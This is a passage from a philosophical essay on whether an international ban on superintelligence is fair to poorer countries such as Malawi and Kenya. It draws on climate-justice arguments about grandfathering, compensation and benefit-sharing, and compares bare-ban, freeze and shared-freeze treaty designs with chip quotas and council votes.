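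These conditions fit a ban quite well. Public infrastructure could offer models below the threshold, and the licences could forbid attempts to train past it. Projects like N-ATLAS, a Nigerian open multilingual model, could continue under a high threshold, and also under the MIRI draft if their training stayed within its limits.

But somebody has to decide when a model is too dangerous to share. In June 2026 a single government made that decision by private letter. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would have most of the power to make it. A treaty could limit that power without leaving a dangerous model in use. For example, it could require the supplier to give its reasons to an international body within a week and to keep an older model running in the meantime. A clinic could manage for 18 days with a slightly worse model much more easily than with none.

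## Does a fair ban require benefit-sharing?

A fund for data centres, or an international body that can question a supplier's decision to cut off a clinic, would make a ban more attractive to Kenya or Malawi. But a ban without either could still be fair if the leading states don't owe other countries these things under the ban. One view is that an equal ban is fair as it stands, and another is that it is fair only if the leading states compensate the others. Some people would add that every state needs a say in running the ban. Others would treat benefit-sharing as an incentive for countries to sign, and deny that fairness determines how much should be shared.

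The most useful philosophical work on this question is about other subjects. Simon Caney, Luc Bovens and Carl Knight wrote about the right to emit greenhouse gases, Aaron James about trade, and Steven Ratner about international law. Their arguments may not fit a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, and Wiaterek and Snoeij write about AI but don't offer a theory of fairness.

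### A ban that is fair as it stands

Suppose a village at the edge of a forest bans fireworks during a drought. Some families live in large houses and others in huts. The ban protects all of them, and it didn't cause the inequality between them. Any poor family that deserves help already deserved it before the drought. Few people would call the ban unfair because it didn't come with a housing programme.

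A defender of an equal ban on superintelligence can argue in the same way that the ban protects everyone, that it did not create the gap between countries, and that any duty to help poorer countries exists without it. If all this is true, a treaty without benefit-sharing might leave a serious injustice in place but would not cause it. Keeping the ban separate from benefit-sharing is also practical, because governments have argued about aid and trade for decades, and a ban that had to wait for them to agree might come too late.

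This defence judges the ban separately from everything else that countries owe each other. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, calls this the method of isolation. He prefers the method of integration, which judges a burden in the light of global justice as a whole. He was arguing against the popular view that everyone should have an equal right to emit greenhouse gases. Caney is an egalitarian, but he thinks justice concerns a person's whole package of goods, so he sees no reason to equalise any one of them. Someone who depends on electric medical equipment may need to emit more than a healthy neighbour, and someone with fewer emission permits may have more of other goods.

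Caney's argument removes one reason for calling an equal ban fair. No country would have a right to build superintelligence, but equality in that one respect does not give Malawi a fair share overall. The treaty itself doesn't necessarily have to share benefits, though, because Malawi could get its due through vaccines, debt relief or better terms of trade under separate agreements. Climate philosophers still disagree about integration, the method of judging fairness across all goods together. A blog post, *The climate justice debate has a baseline problem*, argues that the case for integration is even stronger than most of its supporters acknowledge, while McLaughlin (2024), in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, argues against it.

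Caney also has two answers to the worry about delay. The first is that negotiators can settle for a minimum that no deal may violate, rather than agree on a perfect world. For a ban, that minimum might be that no clinic loses a service it relies on. The second is that negotiating an issue in isolation can also cause deadlock. Brazil, South Africa, India and China refused to discuss emissions apart from development, and China alone produced 24% of the world's carbon dioxide at the time. This answer is weaker for AI, because a treaty on superintelligence could go ahead without Malawi.

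The weakest part of the defence is the claim that the ban did not create the gap. The claim is true, but a strict ban could stop the gap from closing. Suppose the village also forbids anyone to build a house with more than one room until the drought ends. The families in huts would then have a fair complaint, which they didn't have under the fireworks ban alone, even though the village didn't build their huts.

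### Compensation for a frozen lead

People who want compensation believe that a ban could preserve advantages that others might otherwise have eroded, and that those who gain when a rule holds back their competitors should compensate the people it harms.

Suppose a million Kenyans each pay $10 a month for an American AI service, and new rivals would have driven the price down to $6. If a treaty stops those rivals from training their models, Kenyans pay the American company an extra $48 million a year. The treaty gives Kenya a new claim to that money, separate from any claim it has because it is poor. Even if the treaty also protects Kenyans from a catastrophe, that does not entitle the company to keep the money, because the treaty would protect them just as well if the company returned it.

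How much the leading states owe depends partly on whether they are entitled to keep their lead. Climate philosophers have debated a similar question, whether countries that already emit more are entitled to larger emission rights. Most who discuss this idea, called grandfathering, reject it. In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Bovens (2011) gives it a qualified defence based on John Locke's theory of property. Locke thought that people could take things from an unowned common as long as they left enough, and as good, for others. When the common runs short, newcomers have to stop taking from it, but earlier users keep some claim to what they have built up.

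Bovens imagines a lake where people have gone boating since about 1800. By 1960 it is nearly full, so all boat owners get licences, and newcomers can sail only by buying a licence from one of them. He finds very little wrong with this. But if the world had frozen emissions in the same way in 1960, poorer countries could not have industrialised, and would "miss out radically in all aspects of life". Bovens concludes that the early users' claim must weaken when it burdens others too much. It also weakens as it passes to heirs who did none of the work. He would start with unequal emission rights and steadily make them more equal.

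A ban on superintelligence alone is more like the boat licences, because a Kenyan company could still build nearly everything else. A strict cap on training would be more like the frozen emissions, at least if AI became as basic to an economy as electricity.

Bovens's comparison also exposes a weakness in the leading states' case. Another boat makes the lake more crowded, and another tonne of carbon uses up part of a limited budget, but another model as capable as Grok 4 would only take customers from xAI. So his argument might justify letting xAI keep Grok 4, but it doesn't justify stopping a company in Nairobi from training an equally capable model. Justifying that would require a safety argument, for example that newer methods could produce something much more dangerous with the same computation. The comparison fits chips better, because if a treaty caps the world's total, every chip in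 Texas leaves one fewer for Nairobi.

Knight rejects Bovens's property argument for grandfathering because it leaves people born later with nothing to claim. Meyer and Sanklecha (2017) also reject it in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, although they defend grandfathering on other grounds. In *What is grandfathering?*, Knight (2012) distinguishes a strong version, in which past emissions alone decide future emission rights, from a moderate one, in which past emissions are one reason among several. He considers the strong version plainly implausible because it would stop poor countries from meeting their people's basic needs.

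*Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013) defends moderate grandfathering on the grounds that people who have come to depend on something lose more by giving it up. Knight imagines two equally rich people, High, who emits 10 tonnes, and Low, who emits 5. Together they must cut their emissions to 10 tonnes. Equal shares would require High to cut 5 tonnes and Low none, so Knight suggests 6 for High and 4 for Low. If a third person, Poor, joins them, she has the strongest claim, because extra emissions would do her the most good.

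A hospital in California that has organised its work around a closed model is in High's position. It would lose more by giving the model up than a hospital that never had it, which is a reason to leave the model running. A hospital in Malawi would still have the strongest claim to the next chip. AI companies have a weaker claim than High. Knight is reluctant to hold people responsible for costly habits they formed before climate change was well understood, but xAI released Grok 4 two years after hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

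James's theory of trade gives one way to work out how much to share. According to *Fairness in Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, James regards trade as a shared practice, and fairness as a matter of how the participants divide what it produces. In his view, nobody should be worse off than if their country did not trade at all. Countries should equally split the gains beyond what each would have had on its own, though greater need can justify a larger share. Each country should then divide its gains equally among its citizens.

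In the earlier example, a ban raises a poor state from 10 points to 11 and a rich state from 100 to 150. If the rich state only has to make up for losses, it owes nothing, because the poor state lost nothing. If the two should split their combined gain of 51 points equally, each is entitled to 25.5, so the rich state owes the poor one 24.5.

Supporters of compensation have no agreed way to choose between 0 and 24.5. A ban resembles a shared practice because it works only if everyone holds back, but most of what it produces is the absence of a catastrophe, and nobody can hand over part of that. According to the review, James never makes clear what would count as the right interpretation of a practice, and the same problem arises for a ban. There may be little to divide if the ban's purpose is only to prevent a disaster, but there is a great deal if it also manages a valuable technology. James's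 views on patents suggest one way to divide it. He thinks developing countries should be free to use patented ideas because they need them to get a fair share of the gains from trade. For AI, this might mean free use of older closed models.

The baseline is also a problem. Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Fairness in Practice*, doubt that a world without trade can serve as the baseline James needs. A world without a ban is at least as hard to describe as one without trade. Kenya's $48 million depends on rivals that might never have appeared, or that might have been part of a race that ended in disaster.

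### A share without a say

Barry (2014) says that on James's account, nobody has a reasonable moral complaint about a practice of trade that satisfies all three principles. Kenya's government might still have such a complaint about a ban if two other governments could change the terms next year. People who share this worry think that thresholds, exemptions and enforcement are partly choices about whose risks and benefits matter. They think every country bound by those choices should have a say in them, and that chips or money can't replace that say.

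Suppose Malawi's scientists have enough chips to train a malaria model slightly above the legal limit. The MIRI draft allows such exceptions, but the United States or China can veto them. If either does, a gift of more chips won't help Malawi. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that what leading states call sharing may be a form of dependence. They compare it to foreign aid, which rival powers use to gain influence, and say that poorer countries already feel pressure when choosing between American and Chinese suppliers.

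Caney gives this view some support, although he was arguing about something else. He looks for goods that should be distributed equally regardless of what else people have, and finds a convincing case in the right to vote. Wealth can't compensate a citizen for having a smaller vote, because equal votes express people's equal status. He thinks the ability to emit greenhouse gases has no such meaning, but a seat on a council that governs everyone might. James similarly compares trading countries to legislators, who both make the rules and have to obey them. Under a council of two, nearly all the other countries would have to obey rules they had no part in making. The comparison is limited, however, because giving countries equal votes would not give people equal votes. China has about 60 times as many people as Malawi, so if each country had one vote, a Malawian would have far more influence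 than a Chinese citizen.

Ratner's work supports the opposite view. In *Introducing The Thin Justice of International Law* (2015), Ratner argues that a just rule must pass two tests: it must advance peace, meaning the absence of armed conflict, and it must not interfere with basic human rights. He defends the UN Security Council's power to bind every country, and a special role for permanent members, though not for the present five. The veto passes the first test but fails the second when it prevents a strong response to atrocities.

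By these tests, a two-state council would not be unjust merely because Malawi had no seat. Preventing a war between the United States and China over superintelligence would count strongly in the council's favour, while a veto that kept sick people from basic treatment would count against it. But Ratner's tests may not cover the main reason for a ban, because a superintelligence that nobody can control is a different danger from armed conflict. He accepts that his approach doesn't suit every field, such as environmental law. He also treats procedural fairness as distinct from justice, so a council could pass both tests and still be unfair to the countries outside it.

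The best practical argument for a small council is that it can act quickly. If 20 states could each veto a lower threshold, one reckless or corrupt government could keep a dangerous method legal. But other states can have a say without each having a veto. For example, a treaty could let the United States and China lower the threshold immediately for 90 days, but require a majority of a larger council to raise it or end the ban. A needless restriction would then expire, and the two governments could not restart the race to superintelligence by themselves.

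### Sharing as a price

Some people would argue for benefit-sharing without appealing to justice. They would say that governments join treaties that serve their interests, that sharing can make a treaty serve them better, and that many different amounts would be enough to persuade them. Scher and colleagues give the leading states a reason to share benefits. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone elsewhere did.

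Suppose France's participation is worth 30 units to the leading states, and France will sign for anything above 5. Any payment between 5 and 30 leaves both sides better off than no deal. Depending on their patience and bargaining skill, they might settle on 12 or 25, but neither is the one fair price, just as a house has no single fair price when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The ozone negotiations worked partly like this. Caney cites Richard Benedick's argument that agreement was possible only because the parties combined limits on CFCs with money, technology and the threat of trade restrictions.

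Under this approach, however, what a country receives depends on how much the leading states need it, and hardly at all on its own needs. Malawi's participation might be worth 1 unit to them, and if Malawi is frightened enough of the race, it will sign without compensation. It would then get between 0 and 1, while France, which is far richer, gets at least 5. Threats can reduce a country's share further. Scher and colleagues think American and Chinese influence would probably bring in nearly all other countries, even some reluctant ones. They suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage countries to join, and that economic sanctions may apply where stronger incentives are needed.

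The same reasoning applies to the leading states. If the United States and China would refuse any treaty that took away their existing models, then letting them keep those models is a concession that everyone else makes to get them to join. Bovens writes that people usually defend such concessions in climate talks by comparing them to a deal with the Mafia, which nobody calls fair but which is better than a bloodbath. So an American negotiator who says that Malawi's share is only a concession to get it to join can't also say that his own country has a right to its models.

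Fairness could also rule out some bargains without specifying exactly how much benefit must be shared. A country has not really agreed to the terms if it signs only because its hospitals would otherwise lose their chips.

### Three treaties

Comparing three treaties makes the disagreement clearer. A bare ban forbids only superintelligence. A freeze also limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP but lets owners keep existing models. It caps the growth of each country's chip stock at 5% a year, and the United States and China run the treaty. A shared freeze has the same limits on training and on the world's total chips, but it divides the growth in chips among countries by population and gives other states most of the votes on its council.

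| View | Bare ban | Freeze | Shared freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair as it stands | Fair | Fair only where safety requires the limits | Fair, and more generous than it has to be |
| Fair only with compensation | Fair or nearly so, since others can still catch up below the ceiling | Unfair | Fair if the quotas make up for lost competition |
| Unfair without a say | Depends on who sets the threshold and can end the ban | Unfair | Fair if the votes cover thresholds, exemptions and enforcement |
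| Sharing is only a price | Acceptable to states that sign freely | Acceptable only if nobody signs under threat | Acceptable, but so are other amounts |

Even people who think a ban needs no benefit-sharing would struggle to defend every part of the freeze. Safety might require a limit on the world's chips, but new chips within that limit need not go to the countries that already have the most. Inspectors may find it harder to guard chips in many countries than in a few, so the chips should be kept in shared, inspected data centres, with some allotted to countries such as Malawi.

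The shared freeze might also give less than it appears to. Growth of 5% would add about 855,000 H100-equivalents worldwide in the first year. Malawi has about 0.25% of the world's people, so its quota would be roughly 2,200 chips. The quota would only permit Malawi to buy these chips, which would cost nearly $70 million at the 2025 price.

Caney suggests that climate negotiators who control only emission permits can still help very poor countries by giving them extra permits, some of which they can sell to fund health or schools. If Malawi could lease out its chip quota for $1,000 per chip a year, it would earn about $2.2 million a year. A dishonest minister might keep the money, so the treaty could reserve part of the quota for hospitals. Caney discusses vouchers for the same purpose, such as school vouchers, which parents can't spend on themselves.

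All four views are compatible with a shared freeze. None of them gives a country the right to build superintelligence while it remains dangerous, or obliges anyone to hand over a model that could help build it. Governments could therefore agree to a shared freeze while disagreeing about why it is fair. If the leading states refused, which they might, the other countries would have to choose between a freeze without sharing and no ban.

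### An unfair ban in an emergency

Suppose a company appears close to building superintelligence. The United States and China could put the freeze into force within a week, but a shared freeze would take two years to negotiate. If each month without a ban carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, two years of talks would carry a chance of about 21%. Most people, probably including most Malawians, would tolerate unfair quotas for a while to avoid that risk.

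It could therefore be right to adopt the freeze even if it is unfair. Knight makes this point about climate deals that favour large emitters. A country may be right to accept the only deal on offer, but its acceptance doesn't justify the deal, just as a shopkeeper's decision to pay protection money doesn't justify extortion. The emergency would excuse Malawi for signing the freeze, but not the United States for insisting on terms it could have improved without making anyone less safe. A lack of time explains why a treaty has no elected council yet, but not why it gives most of the new chips to the same two countries for the next 30 years.

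Whether peace is part of justice affects what the leading states would owe after a ban. Ratner thinks it is, so he presumes that a rule that advances peace is just unless it interferes with basic human rights. A reply in Ethics & International Affairs (2015) argues that peace is not a component of justice, but that this rarely changes what states should do. It might matter after an emergency ban. If preventing a catastrophe were enough to make the freeze just, the leading states could say they owed nothing more. But if safety and justice are separate, the freeze could be right to adopt and still wrong the countries it held back. This second view seems more accurate, because the safety would come from every country's restraint, while the unfairness would come from the leading states' terms. Ratner would probably want the treaty improved in either case, since he hopes international law will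 move towards fuller justice wherever this doesn't endanger peace.

James's principle about risk supports the same conclusion. He argues that governments should not expose people to financial crises unless they can compensate those who lose. Nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction, so the principle counts against building superintelligence. But the leading states could afford to compensate countries for most of their losses from an emergency ban.

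Some of that debt is easy to calculate. Suppose the freeze lasts two years before a shared freeze replaces it, and states other than the United States and China begin with 18% of the world's chips. They get 18% of the growth during those years instead of the 79% they would get if it were divided by population, which leaves them about 1.07 million chips short. If a fifth of all chips wear out each year, the two leading states could make up the shortfall in one year by replacing only about two-thirds of their worn-out chips and letting other countries buy the remaining new ones. The American company in the earlier example would owe its Kenyan customers $96 million. Other losses cannot be repaid, such as the death of a patient whose doctors waited two years for an exemption.

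The emergency terms should also have an end date. If the United States and China could renew them alone, they might never negotiate anything else. The treaty could instead end the two states' special powers and the division of chips after two years unless a majority of all the parties renews them. The prohibition on superintelligence would continue, so letting the other terms lapse would not restart the race. A halt lasting decades would leave plenty of time to negotiate quotas and seats.
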